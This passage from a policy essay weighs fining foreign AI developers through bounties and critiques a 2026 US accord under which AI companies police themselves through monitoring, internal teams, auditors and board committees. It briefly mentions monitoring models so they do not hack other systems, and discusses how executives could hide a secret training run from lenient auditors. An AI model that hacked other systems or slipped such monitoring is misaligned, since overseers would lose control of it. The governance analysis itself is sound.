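The federal government has more freedom. *Making It Global* compares its proposal with the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, an American law against bribing foreign officials. But that law normally requires some connection with the United States. Lawrence Hoskins, a British executive who had worked in Paris for a French company, was convicted under it, but American courts threw out those convictions because prosecutors hadn't proved that he was an agent of the company's American subsidiary. The law also leaves enforcement to officials, who can weigh a prosecution against the harm to diplomatic relations, whereas a bounty hunter has no reason to do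 so.

The best argument for letting a country punish developers abroad is that the danger crosses borders. A laboratory in Paris that might kill everyone endangers people in Ohio, who have as good a complaint as the farmer in Peru. But by the same argument, Peru and China could fine Americans. If every country could punish anyone whose work it considered dangerous, researchers would soon be afraid to travel. Countries do try foreigners for crimes such as piracy and genocide wherever they happen, but nearly everyone agrees that those are crimes. There is no such agreement about training a large model, and the French researcher may have had her own government's permission.

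Paying people to deliver foreign suspects has gone badly before. In 1990 American drug agents offered a reward for Humberto Álvarez Machaín, a Mexican doctor whom they suspected of helping to torture a colleague. Kidnappers seized him in Guadalajara and flew him to Texas. The Supreme Court held that the kidnapping didn't prevent a trial, and a judge then acquitted him for lack of evidence.

*Extinction Bounties* argues that fining foreigners is very unlikely to lead to war, since only a few thousand top researchers would be affected. That is probably true, but penalties could still provoke retaliation. In December 2018 Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, an executive of the Chinese company Huawei, as she changed planes in Vancouver, because the United States wanted to try her for fraud. Within days China detained two Canadians, and it held them for nearly three years. If a bounty hunter had a Chinese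 AI researcher fined or jailed at an American airport, American researchers in China could expect similar treatment, and a treaty to limit AI would become harder to negotiate.

A country can reasonably fine foreigners for what they do on its territory, and it can refuse to sell chips to laboratories it considers dangerous. To fine people for work done entirely abroad, it needs an agreement with the other country.

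### Companies that police themselves

The opposite danger is that nobody outside the company enforces anything. The terms of the White House accord of September 2026 were to "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves", as Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, puts it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight:

- The company monitors its models during training and use, and makes sure they don't hack into other systems.
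- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it too.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The companies that signed the accord will agree on standards among themselves. The accord doesn't create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single way of testing models. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies met administration officials on 3 December and agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have the board committees meet by then.

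Companies that do all this will be safer. An internal team with real access might well notice a secret training run months before any inspector did. But if the chief executive in the example had signed the accord, he could still have chosen a lenient auditor. If the auditor found the run anyway, she would report it to a board that might want the model as much as he did. The accord wouldn't penalise any of them for concealing the run.

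Other industries suggest when self-policing works. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, American power companies set up an institute to inspect and grade each other's plants. The institute is widely considered a success, but the companies knew that another accident anywhere could close all of their plants, and a federal regulator could already shut down a dangerous one. The chemical industry adopted a safety code in the 1980s, after a leak at a plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The code had no real penalties for its first several years. The management scholars Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) found that firms that had joined reduced their pollution more slowly than firms that hadn't.

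As with the power companies, a disaster at one frontier AI company would damage the rest. But the AI companies are also racing each other, and they operate without federal licences that a regulator could revoke. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits, told the Associated Press that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful. That is a reason to make the audits legally enforceable soon. The accord's text allows for this, saying that the measures could eventually become laws or regulations, according to Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks*.

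Legislators who take up that invitation should first decide who picks the auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the firms that measured their pollution, and these auditors often reported that factories over the legal limit were within it. The economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues (2013) ran an experiment in which some factories instead got an auditor chosen at random and paid from a central fund, with spot checks on the results. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely pass a factory, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.
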